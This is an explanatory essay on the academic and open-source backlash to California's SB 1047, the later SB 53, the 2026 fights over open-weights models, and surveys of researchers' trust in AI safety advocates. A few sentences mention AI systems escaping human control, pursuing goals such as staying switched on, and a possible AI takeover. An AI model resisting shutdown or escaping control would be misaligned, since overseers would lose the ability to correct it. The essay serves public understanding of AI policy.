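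For most of the 228 signatories, interest and argument cannot be separated. They objected that the bill would reduce the supply of open models, and a founder whose product ran on one stood to lose money if that happened. Professors who needed open weights for their research were in a similar position. These interests explain why people paid attention to the bill and perhaps why many of them believed the worst accounts of it. They do not show that the signatories were insincere or affect whether the shutdown duty applied to downloaded models, which anyone could check in the bill's text.

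The number of signatories on each side doesn't measure opinion in the field, because people chose whether to sign and the organisers of each statement recruited people likely to agree with them. The nine professors and about 120 company employees who signed are tiny fractions of their professions. Informed people clearly disagreed about SB 1047, but we can't tell from the lists which view most machine learning researchers held.

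## Did the critics support later, narrower proposals?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but his stated reasons differed somewhat from those that academics and open-source developers had given him. His veto message does not mention open models. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a system, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI capabilities were developing.

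Taken literally, the first reason is an argument for a broader law, which would have alarmed open-source developers far more than SB 1047 did. The second is closer to the view of Jeremy Howard and Yann LeCun that governments should regulate uses and products. That approach is weak against the harms the bill addressed, because someone can ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen without deploying it anywhere sensitive. But Newsom accepted the safety advocates' main premise. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

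On the day of the veto, Governor Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails", the California Governor's Office reported in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, the bill's most influential academic critic; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

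### The call for evidence-based policy

Li had already published a short alternative proposal with 16 other researchers on 24 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Her co-authors included Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan, Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and Ion Stoica, whose name came first on the veto letter. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that if lawmakers wanted "highly committal" policies, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard, because otherwise a law might do more harm than good.

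As interim measures, they proposed transparency requirements for advanced models, perhaps with a registry of the most capable ones, and more research on marginal risk. They also wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real harm, because they thought much riskier models were likely to appear soon.

Their most original idea was a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. For example, people could agree now on what the government should do if tests show that a model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen, even if they disagree about whether that will ever happen. They planned to hold a series of meetings to list the risks, study the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and finally produce the blueprint.

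They never defined the "high evidentiary standard", which weakens their position. A catastrophe that has not happened has no past cases to cite, so a strict enough standard would rule out any law to prevent it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) made this objection to the demand. The slogan of "evidence-based policy" also suited people who wanted no new rules. Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, published an essay called "Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst".

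### What Newsom's experts recommended

The three experts and their colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report drew on people from both sides of the previous year's dispute. Joseph Gonzalez, the second signatory of the veto letter, was a senior adviser. Stoica reviewed the draft, as did Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and Markus Anderljung, who had made the fullest case for licences in 2023.

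The California experts used a much looser definition of evidence than the 2024 proposal seemed to imply. They accepted forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons, and pointed out that people can know a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. They described how tobacco and oil companies had stressed uncertainty in public while their own research pointed to serious dangers. They wrote that AI companies might have different motives, but that governments should not have to take their word.

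They also thought that the evidence of catastrophic risk had grown in the three months since their draft. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model could help novices make weapons. In August 2024, Li's fellow critics at Californian universities had called the benefits of SB 1047 "hypothetical". Ten months later, a report she co-led treated AI-assisted biological attacks as a risk with "unclear but growing evidence".

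Most of the recommendations were about transparency. A 2024 index had given 14 leading developers an average score of 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more about their safety practices, security and testing before release. They also recommended protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Because many companies' terms of service prohibit outside researchers from testing models for dangers, they wanted a legal safe harbour for those who do.

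They largely agreed with Sara Hooker on thresholds. They wrote that training compute "should not be used alone" and would work best as a first filter that is easy to apply, as Heim and Koessler also argued. They also warned against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model.

The experts weighed the familiar benefits of open models against the familiar risks, and noted that open developers had on average been more transparent than closed ones. They suggested that the sites hosting open models could publish download figures to help track how widely people use them. None of the report's eight principles calls for licences, shutdown controls or limits on publishing weights, and the report takes no position on any bill.

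### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Senator Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It differs from SB 1047 as follows:

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations; full duties only for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million |
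| Safety plan | Protocol that had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Published framework, with standards the company chooses |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controlled | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the company discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
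| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public computing cluster | Plan for a public computing cluster |

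Legislators made some of the cuts very late, to satisfy opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, recent amendments had dropped the compulsory audits due to start in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

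The most important change for open developers was that SB 53 does not hold them responsible for what other people do with their models. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so a company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases them, as it would for a closed model. For a company below the revenue threshold, the report needs little more than a contact address, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. The duty to explain how a company protects its weights applies only to "unreleased" weights.

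The university lab and the start-up from the earlier examples would have no obligations under the law. It counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, and fine-tuning another developer's model normally takes far less. A company that spends $150 million on a new open model would still be covered, but its largest fine for a first violation would fall from $15 million to $1 million.

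SB 53 also lets a company publish the weights of a model that it found dangerous in its own tests, as long as it discloses its assessment honestly and follows its own framework. According to the same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version would have required a large developer to explain why it was going ahead with a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Safety advocates therefore gave up the part of SB 1047 that could have stopped a dangerous open release.

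The new law did little to address Newsom's first objection to the earlier bill. It covers only models above the same compute threshold, so it would not have covered DeepSeek's R1. It also uses company revenue, the kind of size measure his experts had warned against. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions after consulting academics, the open-source community and others, but only the legislature can adopt them.

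### Who supported SB 53?

Li gave the clearest sign of approval. In a joint statement in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), she, Cuéllar and Chayes said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. This praise is cautious, and the leaders of a report would be likely to welcome a law based on it. But Li had called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary, and SB 53 kept the same number of operations, so her main objection had evidently been to the duties that applied above the threshold.

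There is less evidence about other academics. Stoica and Gonzalez helped with the report, but that does not show that they supported the law. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes three university researchers in favour of the law: Stuart Russell and Jessica Newman of Berkeley, and Clark Barrett of Stanford. Russell had also supported SB 1047, and the release does not describe Newman or Barrett as having changed their minds.

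Organisations that take a position on a Californian bill usually register it, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the positions as of 9 September:

| Opponent or critic of SB 1047 | Position on SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Welcomed it |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Not registered on either side |
| AI Alliance | Not registered on either side |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed, unless legislators amended it further |

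The silence of the open-source organisations is hard to interpret. SB 53 left out most of what Mozilla and its partners had complained about, including the duty to test for what other people's modified versions might do. They may have been satisfied or had more urgent business. The final amendments were also only days old when the Senate's staff compiled the list. At the least, these organisations did not think the bill was bad enough to register their opposition.

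The University of California registered in favour of the later bill, although researchers at seven of its campuses had signed the statement against SB 1047. The university's administration does not speak for those researchers, and it had its own reason to support the bill, which names the university as the preferred host for CalCompute.

All eight registered opponents were business groups. Some of them repeated arguments from the year before, including objections to provisions that had since been dropped. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, attacked an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the final bill had no cost threshold. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, made a similar mistake when it praised the attorney general's power to revise the definitions, because legislators had already removed that power.

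SB 53 faced less political opposition than SB 1047. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for the earlier bill. Anthropic supported it, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy, which had wanted far stricter rules two years earlier.

### The letter for SB 813

Another 2025 bill, SB 813 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, went further to accommodate the critics by making its proposed testing of AI systems voluntary. Its co-sponsor Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, published a supportive *Open Letter* from scholars of AI, technology policy and governance. They called the bill "a novel and promising approach" that could encourage innovation while reducing the risk of harm to people and property.

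*Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, a California State Senate news summary on McNerney's official website, reported that some opponents of the previous year's wider proposal now supported more modest bills. The wider proposal was almost certainly SB 1047. The summary doesn't name these opponents or say how many there were, so it is unclear whether they included any of the 228 entries on the veto letter. Supporting SB 813 was also a small concession, since developers could decline to take its tests.

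### The new fight over open weights

The conflict over open models continued after the Californian compromise because by 2026 the pressure was coming from Washington. In June, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the federal government might restrict or ban open models, deliberately or by accident. They cited three developments, none of which was itself a ban on open weights: a new executive order on reviewing AI models, a legislative proposal in Congress, and a government order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models.

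Lambert and Xu blamed officials and two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not name any safety organisation. They thought that officials might use competition with China as a pretext for restrictions. They replied that American start-ups relied on Chinese open models every day, so restricting those models would hurt the start-ups and push other countries towards China. They accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and complained, among other things, that Anthropic had weakened its best model when customers used it to improve competing models.

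Lambert and Xu's economic case was stronger than their security case. They argued that openness makes models safer because more people can find and fix flaws, an argument Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had already answered in 2023. Lambert and Xu conceded only that the security of open models near the frontier was "worth monitoring". Weeks later, government tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills gave more cause for concern than that phrase suggested.

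A much larger coalition made a similar case in an open letter on 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies and other organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the same argument against licences in 2023. The signatories also defended distillation as a legitimate way to improve models.

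OpenAI signed later, although it and Microsoft had supported licences in 2023. Many signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that models run on.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which its head, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But he warned that authoritarian governments could build stronger models than the United States and that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Open developers had some reason to worry about that proposal too, because a broad rule against distillation could take away one of their cheapest ways to catch up.

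Willison read the July letter as an attempt to head off action by the US government. This fits Lambert and Xu's account, and suggests that open-source supporters now feared the government most, and that closed-model companies might benefit from its actions. Supporters largely no longer saw safety advocates as opponents, but some of the advocates' arguments persisted among officials, who worried about hacking with open models, a danger that safety advocates had raised in 2023.

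People concerned about catastrophic risk were by then making a different request. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose company had backed the open-weights letter. This request and the open-weights letter are compatible as written, but they could conflict if controlling the pace of development came to mean controlling who may publish a model.

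### Did critics object to regulation or to its design?

Li and her co-authors supported some safety regulation, and called for transparency requirements while Newsom was still deciding whether to veto SB 1047. They were probably not just offering him an excuse for the veto, since Li kept to the same position for a year, including in a report that gave more weight to catastrophic risks than her 2024 essay had. She then welcomed SB 53, which imposed some of those requirements. It is harder to defend the business groups that opposed SB 53 in this way, because the law mostly required the largest companies to publish what several of them already published voluntarily, and legislators had made repeated concessions.

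Support for SB 53 is limited evidence of what critics would accept, because the law never prevents a release. Safety advocates had most wanted SB 1047 to include the power to block a dangerous open release, and open-source developers had feared that power most. A critic who accepts disclosure but rejects every rule that could block an open release has a real objection to how the rules are designed, but that objection rules out most of the designs that safety advocates think matter.

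In 2024, Li and her co-authors proposed a blueprint that would have required them to say which test results, if any, justified keeping a model's weights private. Their answer could have shown how deep the disagreement was. The California report did not specify any such results, and SB 53 leaves the decision to each company.

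## What evidence is there that safety advocates lost researchers' goodwill?

Goodwill here means researchers' readiness to trust safety advocates, listen to them and work with them. The best evidence of a loss would be a survey that asked researchers, before and after the policy push of 2023 and 2024, how much they trusted safety organisations. It would also be evidence if researchers had stopped working with safety advocates, or had written that the policy push changed their opinion of the advocates.

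Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether researchers lost goodwill toward safety advocates. Several prominent critics kept working with safety researchers. Critics wrote a great deal about the bills but very little about whether their view of the advocates had changed. Some open-source developers clearly distrusted particular organisations. There is no good evidence of a wider loss of goodwill among academics, though a moderate loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

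The missing survey of researchers' goodwill towards safety advocates would not have been hard to run. In autumn 2019, 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML answered questions about their trust in companies and public bodies. Someone could have repeated those questions in 2025 and added a few safety organisations to the list. Vael Gates's interviews with 97 researchers in early 2022 could have been another baseline, but no one appears to have interviewed the same people again after SB 1047.

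### What researchers told surveys

The only useful comparison over time is about safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. Asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present, 70 percent chose "more" or "much more". The share was 69 percent in summer 2022 and about half in 2016.

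Support for safety research did not fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the pause letter, Sam Altman's call for licences, the extinction statement and the Center for AI Safety's proposal of a 10^23 FLOP threshold all came between them. The 2022 sample came only from NeurIPS and ICML, but where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from those two conferences had much the same opinions as the rest. The figures end four months before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, so they cannot show how the fight over that bill affected researchers' support.

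The non-partisan Pew Research Center ran a better-timed survey. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,013 experts living in the United States, surveyed between 14 August and 31 October 2024. The sample came from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and 12 percent responded. The first invitations, in August, drew very few replies. The full mailing went out on 3 October, so most of the experts probably answered in the month after Governor Newsom's veto.

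McClain and colleagues asked whether the experts were more concerned that the US government would "go too far" or "not go far enough" in regulating the use of AI. Their answers were:

- not far enough: 56 percent
- too far: 28 percent
- not sure: 16 percent

Experts who feared too little regulation outnumbered those who feared too much by two to one, just after the most bitter dispute over a safety bill. This is strong evidence against the idea that the dispute turned the field against regulation in general. It is weaker evidence about machine learning researchers, because the 21 conferences included business and policy events. The question also did not specify the purpose of the rules. In the same survey, 70 percent were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI and 55 percent about biased decisions. An expert who wanted rules on those subjects could have thought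 SB 1047 a waste of time.

The largest survey comes from University College London and is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part between 20 June and 22 July 2024, while SB 1047 was in the California Assembly. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysis uses only 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the people invited. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

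When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4 percent of the written answers were about existential risk. They present this as a corrective to the attention that safety advocates had won for that risk. The figure is a little misleading, because they counted closely related answers separately. Adding alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) gives at most 12 percent, about as many as named malicious use. Someone whose main worry is disinformation may also still take extinction seriously. But most researchers' chief worry was not the one that had motivated the sponsors of SB 1047.

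Two other results help to explain why SB 1047 divided people. Most respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open source, and two thirds thought that those who build AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Some researchers must have held both opinions, since both were majority views, and the bill made them choose between the two. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source", so it is unclear how many of those who agreed would have supported releasing a model with dangerous abilities.

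O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the earlier survey, and that it treated researchers as forecasters by asking them for the probability of human extinction. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, had also argued in 2022 for considering ways to slow AI down. The objection about forecasting applies less to a simple question about research priorities. But researchers who disliked safety advocates may have been less likely to answer a survey from an organisation they associated with those advocates, which would hide any loss of goodwill.

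### Why support for safety is not goodwill

A researcher can want more safety research and more regulation while distrusting the organisations that campaign for them. Fei-Fei Li supported transparency rules but opposed SB 1047. A researcher can also respect an advocate's motives and think the advocate's bill is a mistake. None of these surveys included a published question about safety organisations, so they could have missed a collapse in trust.

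AI researchers who want companies to adopt safeguards may not want governments to require them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the views of about 250 AI researchers on hypothetical AI systems with feelings or other conscious experience. On a scale from −2 to 2, their agreement that developers should adopt safeguards now averaged 0.79, while their agreement that governments should pass regulation now averaged −0.09, which is almost neutral. The public's average on regulation was 0.81. This is a narrow subject, and the researchers might answer differently about biological weapons.

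Many researchers may also never have had a settled opinion of safety advocates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, with a response rate of about 10 percent. Most (78 percent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the central arguments for worrying about AI since the 2000s, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The sample is small, but it included safety researchers, who would presumably know the term, so familiarity across the field was probably even lower. People who had never heard of the idea are unlikely to have followed which organisation proposed which compute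 threshold.

### What the critics wrote about their own views

No well-known academic or open-source developer appears to have published a clear account of trusting safety advocates and then losing that trust because of a proposal or a bill. Existing statements are mostly about legislation. If the policy push had caused people to lose trust in advocates, one might expect some of them to have written about it.

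The open-source organisations were polite. Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, told a Senate forum in October 2023 that the country needed more funding for open research to maintain its lead in "innovation and AI safety". She began *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* by naming the danger as "secrecy and privatization", a complaint about AI companies. Ten months later, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote in their letter about SB 1047 that they supported the drafters' goal of responsible development. They had reason to be courteous to a senator whose bill they wanted to change, so the letter does not show what their staff thought of the bill's sponsors.

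Other critics were angrier, but still focused on the bill. Andrew Ng's letter *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* describes him as "alarmed" at the bill's progress. Jeremy Howard had warned in 2023 that licences could lead to a disastrous concentration of power, yet in June 2024 he was still offering legislators detailed corrections. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he traced SB 1047's problems to its failure to define "release" and "deploy", and suggested fixes that he called simple and easy to implement. He would have had little reason to do this if he had dismissed the bill's supporters as dishonest.

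In 2023, EleutherAI's Nora Belrose made the clearest first-hand criticism of advocates themselves, complaining that the Center for AI Policy was lobbying without having done its research. 1a3orn's list of proposals to restrict open models also expressed distrust, which was partly deserved, since the list showed that safety organisations had given false reassurances. Belrose and 1a3orn both knew the safety movement well, which makes their criticism more damaging, but neither statement shows that they had previously thought better of advocates.

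Some of the best-known opponents had no goodwill toward safety advocates before the push for regulation, so their opposition is not evidence that the push drove them away. Ng said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yann LeCun was publicly dismissing fears of an AI takeover by 2019. Describing how academics had seen alignment before anyone proposed a licence, Naomi Saphra compared safety researchers to religious recruiters.

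### Whom the critics worked with afterwards

Several prominent critics worked on a report led by a safety advocate, which suggests that they had not lost all patience with advocates. Yoshua Bengio, who had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, chaired the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the science backed by 30 countries and published in January 2025. Its senior advisers included Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan and Dawn Song, who had all joined Li's call for evidence-based policy while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani helped to write the report, as did Elizabeth Seger, whose work on open models they had criticised the year before.

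Contributing to the report took many hours, so it is better evidence of willingness to cooperate than a signature or survey answer. But the report had government backing and made no policy recommendations, so Narayanan could advise on it without trusting anyone who had lobbied for licences. He may have joined partly to make sure sceptics had a say.

The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research published in May 2025, is weaker evidence. More than 100 people took part in the meeting that led to it, which Song helped organise with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also contributed. Most participants already worked on safety or its governance, so their attendance shows little about other researchers.

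Open-source developers cooperated too. In August 2025 Biderman and others at EleutherAI, working with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, published experiments on removing text about dangerous biology from an open model's training data. The work addressed how to release weights safely, the problem that had divided the two sides. The institute is a government body and does not campaign for bills, though some of its staff had come from the safety movement.

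Safety research kept growing at the main conferences. Stanford HAI's 2025 index counted 992 papers on responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety, at six leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a 29 percent rise. The conferences were also expanding. NeurIPS alone accepted about 3,200 papers to its main programme in 2023 and 4,000 in 2024, a rise of about 25 percent, so responsible AI's share of papers seems to have held roughly steady. Organisers did become more comfortable with the vocabulary of safety. ICLR, another leading conference, added the word "alignment" to the name of one of its subject areas for 2025, and AAAI held a special track on alignment the same year.

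This is evidence against a boycott, but it fits equally well with the possibility that researchers kept their distance from the campaigners and not from the science. Companies were also hiring people to make chatbots refuse harmful requests, so students had a good reason to study safety whatever they thought of SB 1047.

### The statement against Anthropic

The most striking later cooperation was against Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, after the company itself warned that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according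 to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The names published on the first day include Hendrycks, Tegmark, Nate Soares of MIRI and the founder of PauseAI. They also include people from the other side of the earlier disputes: Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which had sought major changes to SB 1047; Joseph Jacks, who runs an investment firm for open-source companies; George Hotz, a well-known open-source programmer; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the group a "rare coalition". Hendrycks said its members "disagree on almost everything", as quoted in Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (2026).

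Despite their history of opposition, these people signed the statement and joined a campaign run by the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047. Two years earlier, it would have been hard to imagine an accelerationist doing that. But signing required no agreement about regulation, and the two camps could mean opposite things by the signatories' complaint that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". An open-source developer could take this as the old charge that large companies want rules to keep out competitors. According to Constantin, the center's own complaint is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

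Li, Ng, LeCun, Howard and Biderman are not among the roughly 90 names on the first-day list. Most of the machine learning academics on it, such as David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, already worked on safety. Shared hostility to one company brought some open-source figures and safety advocates together, but the list is poor evidence that academics who opposed SB 1047 had come to trust the bill's sponsors.

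### Other possible causes

Even a documented fall in goodwill would not prove that the policy push caused it, because much else changed in the same years. Most obviously, AI products spread. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, and within a year researchers were dealing with huge commercial investment, secretive laboratories and constant exaggeration. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5.1 percent of respondents named hype as their main worry, more than named existential risk. Among those who did not think human-level AI was inevitable, the figure was 10 percent. Someone tired of hype might count extinction warnings as part of it without having heard of any bill. The same products made safety problems easier to see, which could have increased support for safety research and concealed a loss of trust in the people campaigning for it.

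Companies and political groups were meanwhile working to discredit SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes long letters to legislators in which Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Opponents concentrated on its testing requirements and other safety provisions, and on the threat to open source. Some campaigners attacked the sponsors directly. *Block SB 1047*, from Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World, calls the Center for AI Safety "an extremist organization". Chau ran a campaign group called Alliance for the Future. A developer who first heard of the center from a text like this could have distrusted it without reading any of its proposals. But the campaigners could also cite things the advocates had really said, including the 10^23 FLOP comment, so their influence cannot be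 fully separated from the effect of the advocates' own choices.

By 2026, Anthropic's conduct further complicated the question. Many open-source developers saw Anthropic, the company most closely associated with AI safety, as their main adversary. In July, after it declined to sign the technology industry's letter defending open weights, Masnick (2026) accused it on the technology blog Techdirt of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Resentment of this kind can easily spread to AI safety in general. Any new survey of goodwill would then include resentment caused by a company's behaviour rather than by the campaigns of 2023 and 2024.

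The most vocal critics are also a poor sample of researchers. Chau signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, as did staff of the Abundance Institute and the Digital First Project, which campaign on technology policy. Angry people post and sign letters, while researchers who were mildly put off or mildly persuaded leave no public record. The surveys reach more of the field but have a milder form of the same weakness, because 85 to 96 percent of the researchers invited are missing from the results. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had written AI papers in just over four years. Even if each of the 228 entries on the veto letter were a different member of that group, they would make up 0.14 percent of it.

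## Could the hostility have been avoided?

People who take AI risk seriously were arguing about this question before the fight over SB 1047 ended. Some thought safety advocates had provoked avoidable opposition, mainly by threatening open models. Others thought any serious attempt to regulate AI would make enemies, and that advocates should accept this.

### Richard Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case that advocates had caused some of the hostility themselves. He published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* on 16 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising large sums, gaining influence in governments, recruiting students, and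 trying to stop the release of research and model weights.

He accepted that nobody achieves much without some of this, and that it may be the right thing to do. But outsiders can't check anyone's motives, so they look at who would gain power from a proposal and resist it on that basis. Jeremy Howard's case against licences fits this description well, since he objected mostly to who would end up holding the most powerful models.

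Ngo recommended work that outsiders would see as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they already worried about AI. In a later addition, he criticised the belief that an advocate's job is to "ensure" that things go well, arguing that anyone who needs a guarantee will try to control everybody who might spoil the plan.

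When readers asked what this meant in practice, Ngo turned to open models. He thought that attacks on open source had helped turn effective accelerationism from scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. He suggested that, by default, a proposal should be useless in perhaps 20 percent of the scenarios its supporters fear, because trying to cover those as well provokes disproportionate resistance. He therefore thought that anyone who expects a catastrophe to come from a large company or a government should more or less ignore open source, and compared worrying about it to putting out candles in a burning house. He expected governments, the public and even the companies to want regulation of leading developers within a few years, unless a fight over open source made the idea politically toxic first.

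Ngo made an exception for people whose main fear resembled the one in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, in which competition among many AI systems favours those that displace humans. He thought they were mistaken, but agreed that opposing open source made sense if they were right. The exception is large because Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, which had proposed the 10^23 FLOP threshold and whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. If Hendrycks still held the view in that paper, some of the most influential advocates disagreed with Ngo about where the danger lay, but were not making a tactical error by his standards.

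### Objections to the essay

Sooner or later somebody would have proposed a specific policy that accelerationists disliked, and they would have organised against it. SB 53 offers a partial test of whether the opposition could have been smaller, because it left people free to publish model weights. Business groups still registered their opposition, but the open-source organisations that had criticised SB 1047 did not. Dropping the threat to open models therefore seems to have reduced the opposition without ending it, although SB 53 was also milder in other ways, which may explain some of the difference.

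Another reader objected that Ngo was treating open source as small groups of hackers, when the largest supplier of open weights was Meta. This objection has become stronger, because by mid-2026 leading open models were only months behind closed ones at hacking. Ngo's advice still makes sense for someone who mainly fears that a leading developer will lose control of its most advanced system, but it is much less useful to someone who fears hackers or terrorists, who can do harm with a model well behind the frontier.

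Several readers also complained that Ngo worked for a company that was seeking far more power than any campaign group and would probably benefit from a timid safety movement. He added a note about his employer. The complaint was fair, though readers could judge his argument without trusting him.

A reader who later rated Ngo's essay gave it zero. This reader did not dispute Ngo's facts but thought he had underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue out of America's party conflict without changing the electoral system. That may well be true of national politics, but it does not explain the hostility to SB 1047, because the argument over that bill was largely among Democrats. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The academics mainly complained about the bill's text and the supply of open models, and advocates could do something about both.

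### The talk on sociopolitical thinking

Ngo (2025) made a broader argument in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, published on 27 March 2025 and based on a talk he had given to effective altruists the year before. Their movement tries to do as much good as possible, and many safety advocates came from it. Ngo divided its history into a period of working out ideas, a period of mobilising people and money, and the current period, in which it affects whole countries. He thought that people working at this scale had to worry much more about whether their influence was good at all, because a bad law can do great harm, whereas a failed start-up mostly hurts its founders.

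He blamed environmentalism for obstructing nuclear power and so making climate change worse, and he could imagine AI safety doing similar damage. Blocking open source might hold back research into how models work, and centralising control of AI might make it easier for an AI system to take over.

Ngo saw two rival fears behind the policy dispute. People who fear anarchy, in which anyone can use AI to make a weapon, want central control, while people who fear concentrated power want AI spread widely. He thought both fears were reasonable and wanted rules with checks and balances that each side could trust. He rejected relying on "an agency that gets to veto or not veto AI deployments", which roughly describes a licensing regime, but acknowledged that he had no worked-out alternative.

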